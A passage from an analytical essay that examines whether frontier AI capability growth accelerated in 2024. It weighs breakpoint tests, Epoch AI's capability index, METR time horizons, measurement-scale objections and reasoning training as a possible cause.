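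A break that looks significant in a standard F-test can fail a bootstrap test. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI models' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, looked for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. For one of its measures, the best date was 11 December 2025, with an F-statistic (a standard measure of how much the fit improves) of 7.2. In a series of 15 models with the date fixed in advance, chance would produce an F that high about 1% of the time. The bootstrap put the probability at 12%, so *TasteVal* keeps a single straight line for that measure. The same scan found a clear break in a second measure.

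False bends can also come from errors that accumulate. If one laboratory makes a lucky discovery and the others copy it, every later model benefits and the frontier never returns to its old line. Statisticians say that a series like this has a unit root. It can have long fast and slow stretches while its underlying rate of growth stays the same. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) counts tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends among the field's three major innovations. Researchers who apply BIC, or its milder relative AIC, to benchmark histories treat each model's error as independent of the last, and 17 models are too few to check that assumption well.

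A trend may also have more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998). In one of their procedures, the researcher tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break doesn't improve the fit enough. A frontier series has so few models that a second break would leave only five or six points in each segment.

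### Planted accelerations

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues tested their method for false alarms by running it on simulated data where they knew the right answer. A typical run had 600 models spread over ten years, with capability rising by 0.55 units a year, the rate they had found for real frontier models. They created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose at the same pace, tested each model on a random quarter of them, and kept only the scores that weren't too close to 0% or 100%. In some runs, they made capability grow 2, 4 or 8 times as fast after a chosen date.

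The method's only input was the benchmark scores. It estimated every model's capability from them, searched for the best breakpoint in the frontier series and calculated the slope ratio. Ho and colleagues counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio exceeded a set threshold.

With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

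The method also raised many false alarms. In data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only $1/0.38$, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to 72%. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

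On the real scores, the method put the breakpoint in April 2024. The slope ratio of 1.95 falls just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used, so by their rule they had not detected an acceleration. The near miss means little, since 2 is just a convenient round number. When they added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024. The 38% false-alarm rate doesn't apply directly to this result, because someone watching for an acceleration has only a few months of models after the bend, while the real data had about a year and a half.

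### How far the estimates can move

Epoch AI also tested how much its result depended on particular models. It drew 2,000 datasets at random from the frontier models, so that some models appeared several times and others not at all. The broken line had the lower BIC in about 80% of these datasets, and the lower AIC in even more. This suggests that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models. The test doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because if the original scores bend by luck, most datasets drawn from them will bend too. Finding that rate would require simulating straight trends, as Ho and colleagues did.

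A similar exercise gave 90% ranges for each part of the estimate:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The headline figure of about 90% faster is therefore compatible with anything from 30% faster to three times as fast. The range for the date covers 17 months and ends about three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. That isn't strong evidence against a change that month, because a connected line tends to put the break too early when the frontier jumps. It has to start climbing before the jump to reach the higher scores after it.

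On the time horizon, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024. METR doesn't search for a breakpoint and instead calculates the doubling time from several start dates. METR (2026) published these figures, in days, when it revised its task suite. The brackets are its confidence intervals, where it gives them:

| Models included | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
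| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time gets shorter as the start date gets later, as one would expect if growth had sped up. But all three rows include the recent models, so the rows are not independent confirmations. The last row is also based on the fewest models.

When METR revised its tasks, its estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher recent ones make the fitted line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, mainly because of the new tasks. METR thinks these probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An acceleration of 40% isn't much larger than the change caused by revising the tasks. However, errors that all models share distort a trend less. METR (2026) notes that models' results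 are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual horizons.

### Eight curves on four measures

One can also test which curve best predicts scores it wasn't fitted to. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

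The result could depend on which models count, so Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways:

- It kept only the models that set a new record on release.
- It kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records.
- It recorded the best score available on each day, which stays flat between releases.
- It did the same but drew a straight line from each record to the next.

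The last version accounts for the frequency of releases. If companies start to publish small updates every month, that period will have more influence on a fit that weights every release equally, and progress may look faster than it is. The daily versions contain hundreds of points but no more information than the releases they are based on.

Epoch AI then used expanding-window validation, which imitates forecasting. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until the end of the series. This makes a separate penalty for extra parameters unnecessary, because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly.

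Epoch AI scored the predictions by their root-mean-square error, both for the next score alone and for all scores within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main measure in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever period favoured a particular curve.

Last, Epoch AI checked how secure the winning curve's lead was. It dropped one observation at a time (or, in the daily versions, a continuous tenth of the days) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and doesn't claim it is a formal statistical test.

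Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on those three. But on any one measure, several accelerating curves performed about equally well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Its main conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

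### A sharp break or a gradual acceleration

Epoch AI's original search compared the broken line only with a straight one and left smooth exponential growth for later work. The 17 scores Epoch AI published are enough to try a simple smooth alternative, a quadratic. Its slope rises steadily from about 6 points a year at the end of 2021 to between 16 and 17 at the end of 2025. Its BIC is about 49, roughly midway between the straight line's 50.4 and the broken line's 47.0. This still favours the broken line over the quadratic, but only by odds of two or three to one.

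Six-month forecasts are little help in telling such curves apart. Suppose that from the end of 2025 one forecast follows this quadratic and another continues in a straight line at the same slope. They would be 0.3 points apart after six months and a little over 5 after two years. Both gaps are smaller than Gemini 3 Pro's margin of error, which is nearly 7 points wide.

METR's data has the same problem, as *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues. This reanalysis estimates everything in one model: how hard each task is, how able each AI model is, and how ability depends on release date. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and models from the same date to differ in ability. It then tries four shapes for the growth of ability, which correspond to the following dates for a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years (95% ranges in brackets):

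| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line corresponds to a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), but the true uncertainty is larger than that range because the reanalysis treats the human task times as exactly known. The four shapes describe the existing results almost equally well, but their forecasts range from a 125-year horizon, reached before 2030, to a permanent plateau. A fifth shape, which reaches infinity at a finite date, was uninformative because the data barely changed the date assumed at the outset. *Are AI Capabilities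 Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also fits S-curves to METR's data and forecasts a plateau in the near future.

The four shapes tie partly because of how the reanalysis scores them. It estimates how well each one would predict a single result left out of the data. But the same AI model's other results already indicate its ability, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out whole models, especially the latest ones, would be a harder test and closer to what Epoch AI did.

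A METR researcher objected that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The essay's author refitted the four shapes to all the data, and their scores were still close. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that is hard to fit with a single smooth trend. The author didn't try a broken line because the program takes so long to run. The reanalysis therefore shows that it is hard to choose between smooth curves, but leaves open whether a sharp break would fit better than all of them.

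There is good evidence that progress since 2024 has been faster than a straight line fitted to the earlier years would predict. This is true on the ECI, on the time horizon and in mathematics, and under several ways of choosing the models. The evidence for a sudden break is much weaker. A significant result from a breakpoint search doesn't establish one, because the same test also rejects a straight line when the slope increases gradually.

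A sharp break suggests a cause around one date, while a gradual acceleration could come from inputs that had been building up for years. If the acceleration was gradual, 8 April 2024 is just the date at which two straight lines best approximate a curve, and nothing in particular needs to have happened then.

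## Could the measuring scale have produced the jump?

The ECI's pace nearly doubled in 2024, but this is an acceleration in capability only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI treats changes in slope as informative even though the ECI's units are a convention. This is right if only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the spacing of the points is arbitrary too.

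### Ranks and distances

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30. Measuring a rate of progress requires an interval scale. If three people score 6, 4 and 3 out of 10 on a maths test, the first is probably the best mathematician, but nobody would infer that the gap in ability between the first and second is twice the gap between the second and third. Lewis thinks benchmark scores are likewise evidence of which model is ahead, but not of how far ahead it is.

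The ECI seems to do better because its formula turns scores into distances, but these distances depend on the logistic curve, which is a conventional choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve puts a model that scores 27% one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% level with it, and one that scores 88% two units above. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two versions explained the scores about equally well (86.4% and 86.8% of the variation).

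Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because a different curve would leave the broad picture unchanged. He objects more strongly to the assumption that one shape, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. Under that assumption, going from 27% to 50% on any benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%, whether it tests chess, chemistry or coding. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the capability scale fits the scores equally well.

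The time horizon has a more natural unit, but the pace of progress still depends on whether one measures it by time horizon or by the share of tasks completed. On METR's original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, OpenAI's o3 completed about 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. Each model came out a little under four months after the previous one, so progress in raw score was nearly steady, with gains of 4 points and then 5. Their time horizons were between one and a half and two hours for o3, about 2 hours 20 minutes for GPT-5, and 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, so the second gain in minutes was more than three times the first.

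These horizons are also imprecise. METR gave Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January 2026 estimates, which use the revised suite Time Horizon 1.1, were 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5. The revision lowered the ratio between them from about 2.1 to 1.5.

Lewis finds that the time horizon doubles with about every 6 points of raw score. A chart of raw scores therefore looks much like a chart of the horizon's logarithm, so the choice is between counting minutes and counting doublings. Counting minutes oddly implies that the update from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that human working time grows exponentially as tasks get harder for the person doing them. If so, the exponential growth of time horizons reflects how long people take,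 and the models' underlying ability may be growing roughly linearly.

Some commenters on the essay accepted most of this. One wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees. Another thought that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so linear progress on one is exponential progress on the other. A third replied that even temperature has no single correct scale, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers manage by checking whether a measurement predicts the outcome they need. By that standard, a scale can be useful without being the true one, but its predictions have to be checked.

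### What rescaling can and can't do

The fits in earlier sections already used the logarithm of the time horizon, so the choice between minutes and doublings can't explain the 2024 acceleration. It appears in METR's raw scores as well. A different rescaling might still remove it. Let $c(t)$ be the true capability of the frontier at time $t$, and let the published score be $f(c)$, where $f$ is some smooth function that always rises. The score then grows at the rate

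$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f'(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}$$

Steady progress looks like acceleration if $f'$ increases with capability, and real acceleration can look like a straight line if $f'$ decreases. The quadratic fitted to the ECI scores is nearly three times as steep at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2021. If a one-point gain at the later date represented a little over a third as much added capability as a one-point gain at the earlier date, progress could have been steady throughout. The benchmark scores can't rule this out, because they would be the same either way.

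A true kink is different. Suppose capability grows at the rate $v_1$ until it reaches $c^*$, and at the rate $v_2$ from then on. Just before and just after the change, capability is the same, so $f'$ is the same too and cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{rate just after}}{\text{rate just before}} = \frac{f'(c^*)\,v_2}{f'(c^*)\,v_1} = \frac{v_2}{v_1}$$

Smooth rescaling therefore can't remove a kink or change the slope ratio right at the kink. It can change the ratio between average rates over several years, which is what a broken-line fit estimates. Smooth rescaling also can't remove a level shift. If capability jumps, the score jumps too, by an amount that depends on the scale.

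A choice of scale can create gradual curvature, so strong evidence of a sharp bend would answer much of the argument that the scale could have produced the jump. The ECI scores are only weak evidence for a sharp bend over gradual curvature.

### One artefact behind two measures

The scale could also produce a sharp bend if $f$ had a kink, as a ruler would if its marks changed spacing partway along. Lewis suggests that this happened to both the ECI and the time horizon. If so, the two accelerations of 2024 don't corroborate each other.

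The acceleration on the ECI coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects reasoning models are best at. If the new tests tilted the index towards those subjects, reasoning models' scores would rise faster than their general ability. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. WeirdML, the one measure without an acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. The acceleration looks smaller to him in Epoch AI's mathematics index, where only one test predates 2024, than on the ECI.

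METR's suite also has two main parts: the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), very short tasks that make up roughly the easiest quarter, and HCAST, a set of longer software tasks that supplies most of the rest. A long task requires many steps to go right in a row, which magnifies small improvements. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore raise the score slowly while models were mastering the short tasks and faster once they reached the long ones. Lewis notes that the raw scores start to climb faster at about 25%, close to where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

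This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The ECI formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks don't bend the index by themselves. The tilt towards reasoning would have to bend it, and the slopes are only indirect evidence of a tilt. Lewis concedes that his findings also fit an index that handled steeper benchmarks correctly. Most of the tested models are also recent, so nearly all of them score close to the top on the older and easier benchmarks, and that alone may explain why those benchmarks have shallow estimated slopes.

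The time horizon can be checked more directly. METR lists dropping the SWAA tasks among the changes that alter its results by less than 10%, and 10% is about a seventh of a doubling, or less than two weeks of growth at the pace since 2024. So the join between the two task sets probably accounts for little of the acceleration among models from GPT-4 onwards. It could matter more for a bend that depends on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could do little besides the very short tasks.

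### An earlier dispute about sudden gains

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a mark only if all five are correct. If accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the gain at the end. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the jumps turned into smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two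 all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Later researchers accepted the warning about scoring but rejected the stronger conclusion that all sudden gains are illusions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tests on which models scored at chance until their loss fell below a certain level and then improved. On some of these tests the pattern remained with a continuous measure, such as the probability a model gave to the right answer. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, as in arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

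### When the tests change

A benchmark history can bend because the tests have changed along with the models. Epoch AI launched the ECI with nearly 40 benchmarks and now combines 41. A benchmark is most useful when it separates current models, so benchmark developers design new ones with those models in mind. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If an index adds several hard coding benchmarks at once, a model that is unusually good at coding will rise above the trend, and it will rise further if its developer trained it for such tests. The choice of benchmarks also affects Anthropic's own index.

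Progress in one subject can be a poor guide to progress in another. When METR applied its method to subjects other than software, it found fairly similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify as it has in programming and mathematics.

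One could test for a tilt by refitting the ECI with only the benchmarks that existed before 2024. Lewis didn't try this, because so little data would remain that noise could hide the bend even if it was real. Although he made the y-axis argument, he guesses that the acceleration would weaken only mildly in this test, and that it would also survive replacing the logistic with a different curve.

### Few tasks at the top

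*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off every test designer faces. If all the questions have about the same difficulty, the test measures precisely, but only within a narrow range. Spreading them over a wide range leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisy. METR's roughly 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours.

The effect is clearest for Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon of about 12 hours was nearly two and a half times that of Opus 4.5. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, so on the private tasks Opus 4.6's horizon was about one and a half times that of Opus 4.5. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five long tasks in AI research. The success rate rose from 0% to 100%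 on one of them, and from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. The improvement on those tasks may well be real, but four tasks are weak evidence of general progress.

The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than recorded, which mainly inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% under its standard method, but barely changes those of models before Opus 4.5.

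An error that affects only the latest models can make a trend appear to accelerate. In its January 2026 note, METR raises this possibility for 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no human timing, so if the estimates of how long they take humans are systematically wrong, the measured degree of acceleration is wrong too.

### Revised estimates

A jump can also come from the program that turns results into scores. Until March 2026, METR's program included a penalty that favoured small values of $\beta$, which made every model's success curve too flat. The flatter curves crossed 50% at longer tasks for strong models and at shorter tasks for weak ones, so progress looked faster than it was. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of growth if horizons double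 every four months.

Even the corrected program can give a model a shorter horizon when the model does better. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails at very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tried other reasonable curves, and they lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave all models the same $\beta$.

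These problems are worst for the longest tasks in the suite, which models reached only in late 2025 and 2026. They are good reasons to distrust a sudden rise in the latest time horizons. They are much weaker reasons to doubt the 2024 acceleration, because the models before and after it had horizons of minutes, and METR has many tasks of that length.

Epoch AI has also revised its method. According to its *Our latest work*, it announced a Bayesian version of the ECI in November 2026. The new version estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, rather than one best value, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

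The index sets its scale by fixing the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both released after April 2024. If a new method implies that earlier progress was faster or slower relative to later progress, the scores of older models have to change, and those models have the sparsest data. A breakpoint found with one version of the index therefore needs checking on the next. The Bayesian version gives better error ranges, but it still assumes one logistic shape and a single axis, so the correct spacing between scores remains in dispute.

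### More than one axis

If new training methods improved some skills much more than others, an index with several axes should show a sharper bend on some of them. Researchers rebuilt the ECI in 2026 with four axes, named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. They estimated recent trends over a year and a half and didn't test for a break in 2024. Progress on the agentic axis seemed to accelerate with the latest releases in that period. They reported neither a slowdown nor a similar acceleration on the other axes they forecast. They made no forecast for the legacy axis, because nobody had run its most characteristic tests on current models.

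The four-axis index can't yet show whether the 2024 bend was general. Only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, and the average model has scores on about six benchmarks. With so little data, the program couldn't find a single set of axes until the researchers added assumptions. One was that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, by an amount that grows with the time between them. This assumption, which the single-axis ECI doesn't make, pulls the scores towards a steady rate of improvement and could hide a real bend.

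## Did reasoning training cause the 2024 speed-up?

Researchers have become more confident that reasoning training caused the speed-up. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues wrote only that the growth of time horizons "may have accelerated in 2024". A year later, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposed as its main hypothesis that reasoning had driven much of the recent growth.

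Reasoning training could plausibly have caused the speed-up, because AI companies changed what they were scaling up at about the right time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that companies mostly trained models on growing amounts of internet text from 2020 to 2023. He says that in 2024 they began to focus on scaling up the use of reinforcement learning to train models to write out chains of thought.

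### Reasoning models and their contemporaries

The best statistical evidence comes from sorting models by type as well as by date. When Epoch AI compared curves, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. In those fits, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the comparison for the ECI. It found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models is at 132.6. At 6 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed about nine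 months to close that gap.

For five and a half months, companies were releasing both reasoning and conventional models, so one can compare models of about the same age. Of the seven reasoning models in Epoch AI's data from this period, six scored higher than every conventional model released before GPT-4.5, and the seventh, o1-preview, fell short by only 0.03 points. Four of the seven also beat GPT-4.5. The passage of time can't explain this difference, because developers of both kinds had access to much the same chips, data and published research.

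### Did the trend bend too early?

The most obvious objection is that the ECI's best-fitting breakpoint is 8 April 2024, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model. The same problem appears in METR's data. An independent analyst fitted a broken line to METR's record-setting models and found that the faster trend began in early 2024. The analyst then removed a random fifth of the models, refitted the line, and repeated this thousands of times. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, with a 5th percentile at the start of 2023 and a 95th percentile around 11 May 2024.

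That range is too narrow, because removing a random fifth of the data typically moves an estimate only about half as much as collecting new data would. But even a range twice as wide would end well before September.

A more serious problem is that the analyst and Epoch AI both used connected line segments, which tend to put the break too early when the frontier jumps. Suppose the frontier jumped on 12 September 2024, and every record-setting model from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro lay exactly on Epoch AI's separate line for its type. A connected broken line fitted to those 13 points puts the break in late April 2024. An April breakpoint is therefore about what one would expect from a September jump. Removing models at random doesn't reveal the error, because every new fit still requires the segments to connect.

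The calculation shows that the April date is compatible with a September cause, but it doesn't rule out a real change in April. Epoch AI ran its own search on METR's time horizons and found a break in October 2024, after o1-preview's release, so the dates don't clearly support either explanation.

The objection can also be made without finding a breakpoint. Reasoning training can't have directly improved models that didn't receive it, so if it caused the speed-up, conventional models should have stayed on the old trend. On the ECI, they seem to have sped up too. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best conventional score rose by only 1.4 points. From then until GPT-4.5, a straight line fitted to the record conventional scores rises about 11 points a year. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year and a steep one.

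The flat year may not be real, though, because it depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. If the true score was 121, the conventional frontier was already rising by about 6 points a year before April 2024, and its later acceleration was much smaller than it appears.

METR's original tasks show less sign of an early acceleration. The best time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then to 29.6 minutes for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. All three are conventional models, and the October version outscored o1-preview, which had a horizon of 22.2 minutes, although their margins of error overlap. But going from 8.6 to 29.6 minutes in just under a year is one doubling every six and a half months, which is close to the long-run pace, so these figures don't show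 that conventional models were on a clearly faster trend in 2024.

### Comparing before and after

Researchers often face this kind of problem when a government passes a law or a hospital changes a procedure. They can't run an experiment, but they have measurements from before and after the change. In an interrupted time series, they extend the earlier trend and compare it with what happened. A common version is

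$$y = a + bt + cD + d\,D\,(t - T)$$

Here $T$ is the date of the event, $D$ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards, $b$ is the slope of the old trend, $c$ is the level shift at the event, and $d$ is the change in slope. With $T$ set to 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's two ECI lines give values of about 6 points a year for $b$, 5 points for $c$ and 8 points a year for $d$. Unlike a standard interrupted time series, Epoch AI's comparison sorts models by type, so the old line continues for some months beside the new one.

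The researcher uses the event's known date instead of searching the scores for one, which avoids the false alarms that a search produces. But $c$ and $d$ measure the event's effect only if the old trend would otherwise have continued and nothing else changed it at about the same time.

Donald Campbell and Laurence Ross described a classic failure of these conditions in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968). Connecticut began punishing speeding drivers more severely at the end of 1955, and traffic deaths fell from 324 that year to 284 the next. The governor credited the crackdown. But the state had introduced it because deaths were unusually high in 1955, and they would probably have fallen somewhat after such a year anyway.

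An unusual starting point may also have distorted the AI trend. GPT-4 was exceptionally strong for its date, and no other company's model beat its ECI score for almost a year. A trend that starts at such a model will look slow at first, and a return to the normal pace will then look like an acceleration. Estimates of progress in 2023 also depend on the test. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 8.5 minutes for the November version. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses revised tasks, gives horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for the same two versions. Because the revised figures show almost no progress in 2023, they make the following years look more like an acceleration.

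### When did reasoning training begin?

A model's release can come long after its developer decided how to train it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, worked out from Amodei's essay that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly between January and April 2024. The company released it in June. According to Interconnects' *RL backlog*, a newsletter post about reinforcement learning, OpenAI spent about 18 months getting the initial data to train o1. If OpenAI had finished getting that data by the time it released o1-preview, the work began in early 2023 at the latest.

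If progress really did accelerate in spring 2024, the cause must therefore have been something developers were doing by late 2023 or the first weeks of 2024. OpenAI was already working on reasoning by then, so some of what it learned could have reached its conventional models before o1-preview came out. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

Companies also adopted reasoning training at different times. In Epoch AI's data, the first reasoning models from DeepSeek and Google date from January 2025, and Anthropic's first dates from February. For the industry as a whole, $T$ is a period of at least six months. A frontier series does not show these differences because one company's model can set a record.

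### Other changes at about the same time

A cause other than reasoning training can explain the speed-up only if it also changed around 2024, so steady growth in training compute can't explain it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's revised results, cites Whitfill and colleagues' finding that compute had historically grown by a factor of three to four a year, and argues that the later acceleration came without compute costs growing any faster. Compute could still have contributed if each additional unit became more useful, but we would then need to explain why it did.

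The analyst who refitted METR's data considered three explanations. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It came too early, because OpenAI had released InstructGPT, a model trained this way, in January 2022. The second, chain-of-thought reasoning, fitted the dates better but seemed several months late. The third was a secret technique, which the analyst thought unlikely because anything important enough to change the trend permanently would have become common knowledge.

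That argument against a secret technique is weak. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, and outsiders still don't know exactly what made Claude 3.5 Sonnet so good at programming. In replies to the analysis, some readers suggested that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, such as writing code that must pass tests. People had suspected this at the time because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so much better at software than at other tasks, and it roughly kept up with o1 on software work. DeepSeek published GRPO, a method for this kind of training that takes relatively little compute, in February 2024.

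This explanation fits the early dates well, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. If it is right, part of what people now call reasoning training was improving models before any reasoning model came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then count as a conventional model despite benefiting from some of the same training as o1. Comparing reasoning models with conventional ones would understate the effect of reinforcement learning, and comparing dates would make the acceleration look too early for reasoning training to have caused it.

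Other readers pointed to better training data. In 2023 researchers found that small amounts of clean, carefully chosen text could be surprisingly effective, and developers were using more data about software engineering. Both changes would probably have improved scores gradually. They could explain why conventional models improved in 2024, but not why reasoning models beat conventional models from the same period.

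Competition could also have caused the speed-up. GPT-4 held the record alone for almost a year, and then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took turns setting the records among conventional models. A frontier series includes only the best result so far, so it rises faster when more companies can produce one, even if none of them speeds up.

### What the word "reasoning" covers

Even if the difference between the two groups explains the acceleration, it wouldn't be clear which part of the difference was responsible. Epoch AI calls its split "not a perfectly clean dichotomy", since more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning arrived together.

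Better base models, the models that developers start from before reasoning training, may also matter, though Epoch AI's list doesn't include them. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, researchers had explored reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks before o1. Multiple sources suggest that it became practical for reasoning only with base models from about 2024 onwards, which were good enough to benefit from it. If so, the gain depended on both the better base models and the new training, and there is no simple way to divide it between them, just as with algorithms and compute.

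The computation used for each answer may account for much of the reasoning models' advantage. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes between 63% and 92% of one model's improvement on three benchmarks to longer answers, and the rest to better performance at the same length. Five of the 13 record-setters on Epoch AI's reasoning line are "Pro" versions of OpenAI models, which use more computation per answer than the standard versions. The Pro version of o3 scored less than half a point above the standard version, and the Pro version of GPT-5.5 scored 3 points above its standard version. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, but they suggest that part of the recent climb comes from using more computation per answer.

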